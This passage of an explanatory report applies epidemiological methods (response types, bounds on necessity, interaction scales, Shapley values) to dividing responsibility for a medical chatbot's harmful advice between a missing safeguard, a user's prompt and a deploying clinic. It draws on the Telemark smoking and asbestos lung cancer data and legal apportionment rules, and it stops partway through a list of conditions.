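The limits on ν come from the fact that no type can have a negative share:

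max(r₀₀, r₀₁ + r₁₀ − r₁₁) ≤ ν ≤ min(r₀₁, r₁₀)

Luo and colleagues credit these limits to a 1994 paper by Darroch and Borkent. In the running example, r₀₁ + r₁₀ − r₁₁ is negative, so ν lies between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table shows what each limit implies for the 10,000 harmful conversations with both factors.

| Type | Share of all conversations | If ν = 0.1% | If ν = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | r₁₁ − r₀₁ − r₁₀ + ν | 7,600 (76%) | 8,000 (80%) |
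| Prompt-only | r₀₁ − ν | 1,900 (19%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Model-only | r₁₀ − ν | 400 (4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Either-enough | ν − r₀₀ | 0 (0%) | 400 (4%) |
| Always harmful | r₀₀ | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |

At least about three quarters of these harms required both the missing safeguard and the adverse prompt. The prompt alone was responsible for 15% to 19%, and the model alone for at most 4%.

The shares depend on one another, so an expert cannot pick the most convenient figure from each row. An expert who says that 80% of the harms needed both factors must also accept that none were due to the model alone. The PNs stay fixed as the shares change. The both-needed and model-only shares always add up to 80%, the PN of the missing safeguard, and the both-needed and prompt-only shares always add up to 95%, the PN of the prompt.

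Pearce and Greenland use a cohort of two people to explain why the rates cannot determine ν. One gets the disease from either exposure alone, and the other gets it only from both together. Nobody falls ill without exposure, half the cohort does with either exposure alone, and everyone does with both. The rates would be the same in a cohort where one person responds only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. Likewise, replacing one model-only and one prompt-only conversation with one both-needed and one either-enough conversation would not change any harm rate.

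In the running example, at most 400 such swaps are possible, because removing the safeguard rarely causes harm when the prompt is ordinary. The interval would be much wider if each factor often caused harm by itself. Narrowing it further requires more data, such as data on a secondary outcome, or knowledge of how the system works.

### The bound without monotonicity

Most of this conclusion holds without monotonicity. Of 100,000 conversations with both factors, 10,000 are harmful. If we restored the safeguard in all 100,000, 2,000 would be harmful, and if we changed all the prompts instead, 500 would be. Even if these two groups do not overlap and all 2,500 conversations are among the original 10,000, either change alone would have averted the harm in the other 7,500, which is at least 75% of the harmful conversations.

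Among harmful outputs produced with both factors present, the share that changing either factor alone would have averted is at least (r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁) / r₁₁, if there is no confounding. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the numerator as a lower bound on how common such cases are. These cases include type 1001, in which changing either factor would avert the harm but changing both would not. To exclude that type, we also subtract r₀₀ from the numerator, which leaves at least 74% of these outputs in the type where both factors are needed.

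Monotonicity raises this lower limit only from 74% to 76%, but it reduces the upper limit from 100% to 80%. It therefore matters most to a party who wants to show that one factor was enough. Under monotonicity, the adverse prompt would have produced exactly 20% of the harms even with the safeguard in place. Without that assumption, the figure could be anything from 0 to 20%.

Sometimes only relative risks are available, for example because a company will not publish its harm rates. VanderWeele and Knol show that these can be enough to prove that both-needed cases exist. Divide each rate by r₀₀, so that RR₁₁ = r₁₁/r₀₀ and so on, and calculate:

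RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1

If both factors are monotone, any value above 0 proves that some cases needed both. If only one is monotone, the value must exceed 1, and if neither is assumed to be, it must exceed 2. In the running example, the value is 100 − 5 − 20 + 1 = 76. The tutorial gives a real example of diarrhoea in people infected with rotavirus, the parasite Giardia or both. The relative risks were 2.63 for rotavirus alone, 1.13 for Giardia alone and 10.72 for both, which gives a value of 7.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.13 to 18.92. The whole interval is above 2, so these data are strong evidence that some people fell ill only because they had both infections.

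A population can contain cases in which both factors are necessary even when the value is below the threshold. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, note that the effects of two factors can add up exactly in such a population, as they do in the cohort of two.

### Why a test for interaction can mislead

An analyst might instead fit a statistical model and test for an "interaction" between the two factors. The answer depends on the scale.

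The additive measure of interaction is r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀. It is zero when the increase from both factors together equals the sum of their separate increases. In the running example it is 10% − 0.5% − 2% + 0.1% = 7.6%, a large positive interaction. Under monotonicity, this is the smallest possible share of both-needed conversations.

On the multiplicative scale, interaction is measured by r₁₁r₀₀ / (r₁₀r₀₁), and a value of 1 means no interaction. Here the measure is 1, because 10 × 0.1 = 0.5 × 2. The missing safeguard multiplies harm by five on both kinds of prompt, and the adverse prompt multiplies it by twenty on both versions of the model. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, works on a similar scale when harm is rare. Fitted to all million conversations in the example, it would give an interaction coefficient of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.06. At least three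 quarters of the harms with both factors present needed both, yet an analyst could correctly report no significant interaction, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the two factors acted separately.

VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, there must be interaction on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that two factors "interact" is uninformative. They recommend reporting interaction on both scales and favour the additive one for deciding where to intervene. If the company could run its safeguard on only 100,000 conversations, it would prevent 8,000 harmful answers by choosing those with adverse prompts and 400 by choosing those with ordinary ones. The ratio does not show this difference because it is five in both groups.

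They also explain how rates can come to multiply, using the example of a disease that develops in two stages. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage from 1% to 2%, the other raises the chance of the second stage from 1% to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The effects on the disease rate then multiply exactly, but some people get the disease only if they have both exposures.

The running example could work the same way. Suppose the model drafts an answer and the safeguard then checks it. An adverse prompt raises the chance of a dangerous draft from 0.5% to 10%, and the safeguard lets through one in five dangerous drafts. These two steps reproduce all four harm rates.

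This design would also determine ν, provided the remark doesn't affect what the safeguard catches. The missing safeguard can cause harm by itself only if the draft is dangerous even with an ordinary prompt, and the prompt can cause harm by itself only if the safeguard lets the dangerous draft through. But a conversation that meets both conditions would be harmful with neither factor present, so it belongs to the always-harmful type. The either-enough type is therefore impossible, ν equals r₀₀, and under monotonicity the both-needed share is exactly 76%. The argument fails if the safeguard reads the user's message along with the draft, because the friend's remark could then affect both the draft and what the safeguard catches.

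### Smoking and asbestos in Norway

The standard data for this problem come from Telemark, a county in Norway. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuberculosis screening programme there in 1982 and 1983, in which men also answered questions about smoking and about asbestos dust at work. The lung cancer rates were 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

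Under monotonicity and no confounding, these rates give a PN of 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos in a man with both exposures and lung cancer. For such men, the types have the following shares:

| Type | Share of cancers |
|---|---|
| Both-needed | 67–79% |
| Smoking-only | 6–18% |
| Asbestos-only | 0–12% |
| Either-enough | 0–12% |
| Always ill | 3% |

Even without assuming monotonicity, removing either exposure would have prevented at least 64% of the cancers. On the multiplicative scale, however, VanderWeele and Knol calculate an interaction of 0.78, using a slightly lower baseline rate of 0.11%. A value below 1 means that the combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate effects, so someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that each exposure reduced the other's effect.

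The bounds treat the four rates as exact, but the asbestos-only rate comes from 5 cancers among 749 men. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.2% to 1.6%. If the true rate were 1.6% and the others stayed the same, the lower bound on the both-needed share would fall from 67% to 46%.

To get a single figure, Darroch and Borkent proposed choosing the mixture with maximum entropy, which spreads people over the types as evenly as the rates allow. For Telemark, this gives 69% both-needed. The figure is a reasonable convention, but it adds no information about ν beyond the interval.

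A high rate with both exposures does not by itself mean that most cases needed both. When Luo and colleagues changed only the rate with asbestos alone in the Norwegian data, from 0.67% to 4%, the both-needed share fell to between 0 and 11%, and the asbestos-only share rose to between 68% and 79%. Telling these two situations apart requires the rates with only one factor present, so an AI company has to measure how its safeguarded model handles adverse prompts and how the model without the safeguard handles ordinary ones.

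### When the company can randomise only the model

A company can assign model versions to conversations at random, but its users choose their own prompts. VanderWeele and Knol explain that this kind of half-randomised study gives valid estimates of the safeguard's effect among people who write adverse prompts and among people who write ordinary ones. It does not show whether the prompts themselves cause the difference between the two groups, and the both-needed share depends on that.

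Suppose again that people who play down their symptoms have harder cases. If they had written ordinary prompts, 1% of their conversations would have been harmful with the safeguard and 2.5% without it, instead of the 0.1% and 0.5% seen among other users. The rates for their adverse prompts stay at 2% and 10%. Under monotonicity, the shares change as follows:

| Type | No confounding | Harder cases |
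|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 76–80% | 65–75% |
| Prompt-only | 15–19% | 0–10% |
| Model-only | 0–4% | 5–15% |
| Either-enough | 0–4% | 0–10% |
| Always harmful | 1% | 10% |

Most of the harms still need both factors, but when only one is responsible, it is now more often the model than the prompt. Model-only harms exceed prompt-only harms by five percentage points whatever the value of ν, whereas without confounding, prompt-only harms were more common by fifteen points. The developer can therefore use the logged rates to argue that the prompt was more often the sole cause only if users with adverse prompts have cases no harder than other users' cases.

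### Safeguards that backfire

A safeguard violates monotonicity if it replaces good advice with a vague notice. So does a friend's remark if it prevents harm, for instance by leading the model to explain why the friend is wrong. Two faults can also cancel each other out. Pearce and Greenland recall Miettinen's example of drugs that make the blood dangerously acidic or alkaline. Either kind may kill a patient on its own, but a careful combination might be harmless. The same could happen with a chatbot if the version without the safeguard tended to exaggerate risks and the user's wording played them down.

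If a developer defends a missing safeguard by showing that it sometimes backfires, this evidence raises the probability that its absence was necessary for the harm. Suppose the safeguard would have caused the harm in 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations with adverse prompts. The safeguarded model's harm rate is still 2%, so only 1,000 of its 2,000 harmful answers would also have occurred without the safeguard. Restoring it would have prevented 9,000 of the 10,000 harms in the log, so the PN of the missing safeguard rises from 80% to 90%. The share of harms that changing either factor would have averted also rises, from at least 75% to at least 85%. The backfires weaken the case that the company should have installed the safeguard, because it would have caused 1,000 new harms while preventing 9,000. But the man with the tight chest is not among those 1,000 cases, because he received dangerous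 advice without the safeguard.

Overall harm rates can hide backfires that subgroup rates sometimes reveal. VanderWeele and Knol describe a comparison of two breast cancer therapies, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without. Women under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels more often stayed free of disease without tamoxifen, while every other group did better with it. A company could likewise compare its two model versions separately for chest pain, overdoses, infections and so on. If the company had assigned the versions at random and the safeguarded version had the higher harm rate in any group, monotonicity would be false for that group, even if the safeguard reduced harm overall.

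## Turning causes into shares, and the choice of comparison

About three quarters of the harms needed both factors, but that alone does not determine how to divide responsibility for them. Luo and colleagues divide it in two steps. First, they use a rule that assigns, for each response type, a fraction of responsibility to the model factor, a fraction to the prompt factor and the rest to the background, which covers everything else. Then, because nobody knows which type a given conversation belongs to, they average these fractions over the types it might be, weighting the more common types more heavily. Each factor's average is its responsibility share.

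### The equal-split rule

The simplest rule assigns responsibility only to factors that played an active part. A single active factor gets all of it, and two active factors get half each.

| Type | Model | Prompt | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Either-enough | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model-only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt-only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always harmful | 0% | 0% | 100% |

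How common each type is depends on ν, the unknown probability that harm would occur both with the model alone and with the prompt alone. At the lowest possible ν in the running example, 76% of the harms needed both factors and 4% came from the model alone, so the model's share is half of the 76% plus all of the 4%, or 42%. At the highest possible ν, 80% needed both, 4% were of the either-enough type and none came from the model alone. The model's share is then half of the 80% plus half of the 4%, which is again 42%.

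The two results agree because of how the types trade off. Raising ν by one conversation replaces one model-only and one prompt-only conversation with one both-needed and one either-enough conversation. The model loses full responsibility for one conversation and gains half the responsibility for each of two. In symbols, the model's share is:

[½(r₁₁ − r₀₁ − r₁₀ + ν) + ½(ν − r₀₀) + (r₁₀ − ν)] / r₁₁

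The ν terms cancel, which leaves only the harm rates:

Model: (r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁ = (10 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.1) / 20 = 42%

Prompt: (r₁₁ + r₀₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁ = (10 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 20 = 57%

Background: r₀₀ / r₁₁ = 0.1 / 10 = 1%

Under no confounding and monotonicity, the data identify the shares even though they do not identify the types. The prompt's share exceeds the model's by (r₀₁ − r₁₀) / r₁₁, or 15 percentage points. The larger share therefore always goes to the factor that causes harm more often by itself. If only one factor was present, its share equals its PN. For example, when the model with the safeguard gives a harmful answer to an adverse prompt, the prompt's share is 95% and the background's is 5%.

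The formula can be wrong if a safeguard sometimes backfires. In the earlier example where the safeguard would have caused 1,000 new harms, applying the equal-split rule to the 10,000 harmful answers in the log gives the model 47% and the prompt 52%. The harm rates have not changed, so the formula still gives 42% and 57%.

### Why this is the Shapley value

The same shares follow from the two PNs, which added up to 175%. If we fixed the model and the prompt one after the other in all 100,000 conversations, we could credit each fix with the harms it prevented.

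| Order | Model | Prompt | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the safeguard, then change the prompt | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Change the prompt, then restore the safeguard | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| Average of the two orders | 42% | 57% | 1% |

The factor removed first gets credit for every harm that needed both factors, so its figure equals its PN. Averaging each factor's figure over both orders eliminates this advantage. Epidemiologists call the result an average attributable fraction. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines it with potential outcomes and traces it to a 1995 paper by Eide and Gefeller.

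In game theory, the average over all orders is called the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces together. Here the group is the two factors, and together they produce the risk. The risk is 0.1% with neither factor, 0.5% with the missing safeguard alone, 2% with the adverse prompt alone and 10% with both. The missing safeguard adds 0.4 points if it is added first and 8 points if it is added second. The average is 4.2 points, which is 42% of the joint risk of 10%.

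Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply it to people who jointly cause an injury. They explain that it is the only rule with all four of the following properties:

- The shares add up to the whole damage.
- A party that never makes a difference pays nothing.
- Two parties in the same position pay the same.
- Dividing two harms separately gives the same totals as dividing them together.

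In *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors*, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2021) report that Cox proved a parallel result in epidemiology, that only the Shapley value satisfies three similar conditions for allocating a disease risk.

Additivity, the last property on the list, also shows why ν cancels. For a single conversation, the equal-split rule is the Shapley value with outcomes of 0 or 1 in place of risks. The shares summed over all conversations therefore equal the Shapley value of the totals, which depend only on the four harm rates.

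Additivity is also the property that most needs justifying. Ferey and Dehez give an example where A and B pollute one fish farm while B and C pollute another. Under an additive rule, B owes the same total whether a court settles the two cases together or separately. That is a good reason to want additivity, but Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano mention researchers who give it up and divide risk by proportional weights instead. If we divided the 99% that is not background in proportion to the two PNs, the model would get 45%. The model would get only 17% if we divided that share in proportion to the harm each factor adds by itself.

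The developer might also object to averaging over orders at all. It released the model before the user wrote the prompt, so it could argue for following the order of events, which gives the model 4% and the prompt 95%. Advertisers often use an even more lopsided rule called "last-click attribution", which Luo and colleagues cite as an example. It credits a sale entirely to the last advertisement the buyer clicked, although an earlier one may have made the buyer more receptive.

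### What other rules give

Other rules also produce a single value if they satisfy what Luo and colleagues call structural balance. For harms with both factors present, a factor's fractions in the both-needed and either-enough types must add up to the same total as its fractions in the model-only and prompt-only types. For the model under the equal-split rule, this is 50% + 50% = 100% + 0%. Changing ν replaces one pair of types with the other, so it does not affect the value when the two totals are equal.

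If the two sums are unequal, the share is an interval whose width is their difference times the range of ν, divided by r₁₁. Suppose a court puts three quarters of the responsibility on the model whenever both factors were active. The sums for the model are then 150% and 100%, and ν has a range of 0.4 points, so the width is 0.5 × 0.4 / 10, or 2 percentage points. The model's share is between 61% and 63%.

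The choice of rule therefore matters far more here than the uncertainty about types. The same is true of the Norwegian lung cancer data. For a man with both exposures, Luo and colleagues calculate:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Balanced | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
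| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The balanced rule satisfies the balance condition but attributes 40% of a cancer that needed both exposures to the background, to allow for the patient's own vulnerability. The workplace-oriented rule attributes 60% of such a cancer to asbestos. Each interval is only about 1.2 points wide, but smoking's share varies by almost 30 points across the rules, and the choice of rule also affects which exposure has the larger share.

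The intervals can be much wider when only one factor was present. For a smoker who never worked with asbestos, smoking's share under the workplace-oriented rule is anywhere from 36% to 59%. The share is 40% if only smoking could have caused his cancer and 80% if asbestos could have caused it too, and the rates provide little information about which type he is.

Sometimes the data are lopsided enough that the choice of rule matters less. When Luo and colleagues raised the cancer rate with asbestos alone to 4%, asbestos had the larger share under all four rules. Even under the smoking-oriented rule, smoking's share was only 32% to 33%. A more extreme rule could still make smoking's share larger, so the agreement depends on which rules people consider reasonable.

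Reasonable people do disagree, even about whether a factor bears more responsibility when it was needed or when it was enough. The balanced rule gives each exposure 30% of a both-needed cancer and 40% of an either-enough one, on the grounds that a factor sufficient by itself is more responsible. A measure by Chockler and Halpern ranks the two types the other way round. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give its formula as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other factors one must change before the outcome depends on this one. In a both-needed conversation k is 0, so each factor scores 1. In an either-enough conversation k is 1, so each scores ½. (These scores measure degrees of responsibility and need not add up to 1.)

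The balanced rule also assigns asbestos 20% of the responsibility for a cancer that only smoking caused. That seems hard to defend as causal responsibility, since the man would have had the same cancer without the asbestos. Someone might still want the 20% as a penalty for exposing workers to a hazard, but that penalty would apply whether or not the exposure did any harm in this case.

### Fault and intention

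Courts often want each party's share to reflect how badly it behaved. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, take equal division as the natural starting point when every act was necessary for the harm, and let a judge change the weights to reflect negligence. They also propose limiting the judge's adjustments so that nobody pays less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage they added to what the others would have caused.

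For the average harm in the running example, these limits allow the model a share between 4% and 80% and the prompt a share between 19% and 95%. These are the figures for the two orders in the table above, and the equal-split shares lie exactly halfway between them. But for a conversation known to be of the either-enough type, the limits contradict each other, because each factor alone would have caused all the damage, yet neither adds anything to the damage the other would have caused.

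Weights may be essential in the case of the man with the tight chest. He only mentioned what his friend thought, yet a prompt share of 57% would put most of the responsibility on him, the person the advice endangered. A user who wrote the same remark to trick the assistant into giving dangerous advice would get the same share, because the harm rates don't account for motives.

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes a rule that would distinguish between these two users. The rule grades each party by how specifically they intended the kind of output that occurred, and by what they knew or should have known about the risk. Someone who picks the objective for training a model has no particular answer in mind, but may well know that a certain kind of dangerous answer is likely. The rule includes facts that seem relevant to blame and that the causal shares leave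 out, but Hilbert gives no formula for turning them into percentages.

People's intuitions about causes follow another pattern. Carro found that participants assigned more causal responsibility to an AI when it chose the means to a goal, and more to the human when the human had set both the goal and the means. A rule based on these intuitions would make the model's share depend on how much freedom the user gave it.

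Luo and colleagues write that "a full normative analysis of how such rules should be chosen" is beyond their paper, and that the fractions for each type require expert knowledge of the field. Data from more conversations would make the 42% more precise but could not show that equal splitting is fair, because that is a value judgement. An expert who reports a share should therefore also report the rule used to calculate it.

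### Compared with which model and which prompt?

Even under the equal-split rule, the shares depend on the reference conditions. In the table below, the harm rate for what actually happened is always 10%, and only the comparison changes.

| Reference model | Reference prompt | r₀₀ | r₀₁ | r₁₀ | Model | Prompt | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | No prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
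| With the safeguard | Ordinary | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| With a weaker safeguard | Ordinary | 0.4% | 8% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 85.5% | 4% |
| Never wrong | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| With the safeguard | Milder remark | 1% | 2% | 5% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The comparison in the top row is useless because it gives a 50:50 split for every incident, however good the model or strange the prompt. There is no output without both a model and a prompt, so every harm needs both. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano describe a similar method for deaths from a disease, which divides each death equally among the patient's recorded illnesses. They defend it for cases where nobody can investigate the individual deaths. That defense doesn't apply to a company that can measure harm rates with and without a safeguard.

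Switching to the weaker reference model lowers the model's share of the same incident from 42% to 10.5%, which favors the developer. The weaker model's safeguard prevents only a quarter as many dangerous answers as the original reference model's, so most of the harms would have occurred with it too. The prompt's share rises to 85.5%, although the user wrote the same words and the prompt's PN is still 95%.

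The user's side can also choose a comparison that favors it. If the reference prompt contains a milder reassuring remark than the actual prompt, it already leads to many harmful answers, so the difference between the two prompts accounts for less. The prompt's share falls to 30% and the model's rises to 60%.

A reference condition therefore needs a justification that does not depend on the result. Ferey and Dehez compare what happened with what would have happened if a party had not acted wrongfully, rather than if the party had not existed. Hilbert asks whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. Once a foreseeable kind of harm has occurred, Hilbert would require the company to prove that no such design could have. This standard rules out using the model that is never wrong as a reference, because nobody can build it. In the running example, it also makes the weaker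 safeguard hard to defend as a reference, because the company was already using the better one in half of its conversations.

Judging the prompt by the same standard nearly doubles the developer's share, from 42% to 80%, if we accept that patients may tell a medical assistant what their friends think. The properly behaved patient in the comparison then writes the same prompt, so only the model differs from its reference and the calculation reduces to the case of a single factor. The model's share is its probability of necessity (PN), 80%, and the other 20% goes to the background.

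When several references seem reasonable, an analyst can average over them. Urbaniak and colleagues do this by giving each alternative a probability. With equal probabilities for the original and the weaker safeguard, the model's equal-split share would be about 26%. Averaging is more honest than picking one reference without saying so, but it lets the parties argue about the probabilities.

The shares can also depend on when the imagined change takes effect. Ferguson and colleagues note that "removing" a risk factor in these calculations means imagining that it was never there, rather than that it was taken away at some point. In a long conversation, a safeguard that worked from the first message might have changed everything the user wrote afterwards, whereas one switched on just before the last answer could change only that answer. Ferguson and colleagues' method accounts for these indirect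 effects, for example when a better diet also lowers blood pressure. Luo and colleagues' formula does not, because they assume that neither factor influences the other.

### Tracing the causes of a single failure

A rival approach starts from one particular event instead of harm rates. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, by Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, uses a version of it to divide liability among the suppliers of a machine's parts. The paper describes the machine with a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each part's output from its inputs. Each part also has a specification of what it should do, which serves as the reference condition. The manufacturer and suppliers can agree on the specification in a contract before anything goes wrong.

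A set of parts is a cause of the failure if replacing all of them with parts that meet their specifications would have prevented it, and replacing only some of them would not. In one example, a car's control unit multiplies the speed by a measure of how close an obstacle is, adds a constant, and brakes with the resulting force. The speed and distance sensors should each read 10 but read 20, and the control unit adds 20 instead of 10. The braking force is therefore 420 instead of 110, and a force of 250 or more counts as a failure. Correcting either sensor alone would have reduced the force to 220, so each sensor is a cause. Correcting only the control unit would have reduced it to 410, so the control unit is not a cause, although it was faulty.

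A part's share depends on how much of the failure remains when that part is faulty and the others in its causal set work properly. In another example, preventing the failure requires correcting both the speedometer and the radar. Correcting only the speedometer would bring the force close to the limit, while correcting only the radar would leave it far above. The speedometer's supplier therefore bears about 80% of the responsibility and the radar's about 20%. In this report's terms, this is an either-enough case, which the equal-split rule would divide 50:50.

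The difference arises because a braking force can be more or less excessive. If an answer is either harmful or not, there is no distance to measure. For two factors under monotonicity, the method of Aryan and colleagues then gives the same fractions as the equal-split rule for each type, except that it assigns no liability when the failure would have happened anyway. The evidence still differs. Aryan and colleagues find the type by recalculating a single event with parts replaced, while Luo and colleagues average over types they cannot observe.

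Aryan and colleagues also compared their shares with Shapley values in randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 parts, with 1,000 systems of each size. When they considered causal sets of up to three parts, the two methods usually agreed exactly. The total difference between the shares, which can range from 0 to 2, exceeded 0.4 in at most 7% of the systems at each size. These were simple linear systems, so the agreement may not carry over to language models.

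To use this method on a chatbot, someone has to decide whether the prompt is part of the system or an outside condition. Aryan and colleagues treat outside conditions, such as extreme weather, as inputs to the model and divide liability only among the parts. Suppose the harm required both the friend's remark and the missing safeguard. If the remark counts as an outside condition, the missing safeguard bears 100% of the liability. If the prompt counts as a part with its own specification, the missing safeguard bears 50%. It is hard to imagine a specification for patients describing chest pain like the one a radar supplier can sign.

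One clear advantage of structural models over response types is that they can show which process actually produced the outcome. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. It rejects Alice, who has a bad credit score. A man with her score would also have been rejected, and so would a woman with a good score. This is therefore an either-enough case, and under the equal-split rule, her sex and her credit score would share the blame equally. But her sex was the actual cause, because the bank never looked at her score. Theories of actual causation can give this answer by holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

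Similarly, suppose a medical assistant without the safeguard copies its answer from an outdated web page before it processes the friend's remark. The remark might have been enough to mislead the assistant with the safeguard, but it played no part in this answer. We cannot tell this from the four potential outcomes, because they would be the same if the remark had contributed.

Urbaniak and colleagues can estimate their scores by simulation, but only from a causal model of the system, so the analyst needs to know how the system works. They acknowledge that many different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. Engineers wrote the equations for a car's braking system, but nobody has comparable equations for how a language model turns a friend's remark into a piece of advice.

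### When a third party contributes

Many AI products involve a deployer, a business that builds a service on someone else's model and gives it standing instructions. Suppose a clinic deployed the medical assistant and instructed it to keep patients calm, and that the harm rates in the running example are those with this instruction. With a neutral instruction, they might have been lower:

| Other factors present | Neutral instruction | "Keep patients calm" |
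|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Missing safeguard | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Adverse prompt | 1% | 2% |
| Both | 4% | 10% |

Three factors have eight combinations, and each may or may not lead to harm, so there are 2⁸ = 256 response types, compared with 16 for two factors. Monotonicity reduces the 256 types to 20, and the 16 to 6. The eight harm rates then leave 11 unknowns, whereas with two factors the only unknown was ν. Luo and colleagues describe the extension to three or more causes as an open problem.

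The Shapley value is still easy to calculate because it needs only the eight rates. Averaging over all six orders in which the three factors can be added gives the model 33%, the prompt 44%, the clinic's instruction 22% and the background 1%.

With three factors, though, the Shapley value doesn't always split responsibility equally among the active ones. In an example by Ferey and Dehez, salmon die once a pond contains 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 releases 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 release 30 each. Firm 1's release was necessary for the deaths, but not sufficient without one of the others. It takes the pond over the limit in four of the six possible orders, so firm 1's Shapley value is two thirds, and the other two firms bear one sixth each. Equal splitting would give each firm a third.

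Equal splitting would also lose the main statistical advantage of the Shapley value, which is that harm rates determine each factor's total share. Suppose one harm needs factors 1 and 2, and another needs factors 1 and 3. In a second pair, one harm needs all three factors, and the other needs factor 1 plus either of the others. Both pairs produce the same harm rates, and factor 1 has the same total Shapley value in both. Under equal splitting, however, factor 1 gets half of the responsibility for each harm in the first pair and a third for each in the second.

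Real supply chains can be longer still, such as one Hilbert describes in which different companies provide the training data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it before a user writes a prompt. These five factors have 32 combinations and more than four billion response types. A Shapley value would require a harm rate for each combination, including many that no company has ever run. The number of orders also grows quickly, although Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a random sample of at least 1,000 is accurate enough.

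The shares also depend on which causes the analyst includes. If the analyst takes the clinic's instruction as given, its 22% is split between the model and the prompt. The model's share rises by 9 points and the prompt's by 13, returning them to the original 42% and 57%.

Jurors may shift blame in a similar way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans divided fault for accidents involving AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About a third put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company.

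Splitting one party's conduct into several factors changes the result too. Suppose the developer had written the instruction to keep patients calm. With the same harm rates and reference conditions, the developer's share is 55% (33% + 22%) if the instruction and the missing safeguard count as two factors, but 47% if they count as a single factor, present or absent together. A plaintiff would therefore gain by listing as many separate faults as possible, so the parties need to agree on what counts as one factor before anyone calculates the shares.

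## Using a secondary outcome to learn whether both were needed

The share of harms that needed both factors depends on ν, the probability that harm would occur with each factor alone, although the equal split does not. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* proposes estimating ν from a secondary outcome (W), a recorded variable whose distribution differs between response types. In the paper's smoking example, W is body weight. For the medical assistant, it might be a doctor's grade of how dangerous each answer was.

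The same idea works for a long list of adult heights with no record of sex. A statistician can estimate the proportion of women by finding the two bell curves that best add up to the overall distribution. Here the groups are response types instead of sexes, and there are more than two.

### From curves to response types

Suppose ν is 0.35% in the running example, although the company doesn't know this. The harmful outputs then have the following mix of types:

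| Type | Only the prompt is adverse | Only the safeguard is missing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | – | – | 78.5% |
| Prompt-only | 82.5% | – | 16.5% |
| Model-only | – | 30% | 1.5% |
| Either-enough | 12.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Always harmful | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The company sees only the grades in each column. If each type's grades follow their own bell curve, the company can separate a column into its curves and measure what percentage of the column each one makes up, but it can't tell which type each curve belongs to.

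To find the names, the company multiplies each percentage by the harm rate for its column, which turns it into a share of all conversations:

- **Only the prompt is adverse:** 1.65%, 0.25%, 0.1%
- **Only the safeguard is missing:** 0.25%, 0.15%, 0.1%
- **Both:** 7.85%, 1.65%, 0.25%, 0.15%, 0.1%

The 0.1% is the always-harmful type, because it equals the harm rate when neither factor is present. The 7.85% appears only in the last list, so it must be the both-needed type. The four harm rates then give the other shares by subtraction.

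This argument uses W only for harmful outputs, so in principle the company could leave the 985,600 safe conversations ungraded. It also provides a partial check on the assumptions. The harm rates imply that the always-harmful type makes up 5%, 20% and 1% of the three columns, whatever ν is. If none of the fitted curves has roughly these sizes, the assumptions or the fit is wrong.

### What the two theorems assume

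The paper's first theorem assumes monotonicity and no confounding. It also assumes that W follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each type and each combination of factors. Two types may have the same average or the same spread, but not both. Other families of distributions also work if statisticians have shown that their mixtures separate uniquely. The factors may affect W, and the company may record W after the harm.

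The second theorem drops monotonicity, so all 16 types are possible and each column of harmful outputs can contain eight. The company now needs W for safe conversations too, because it identifies a type by whether it appears among the harmful or the safe outputs under each of the four combinations. To recognise the same type under different combinations, it needs one of three further conditions:

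- All 16 types have different shares of the population.
- The average of W depends only on the type, and is different for every type.
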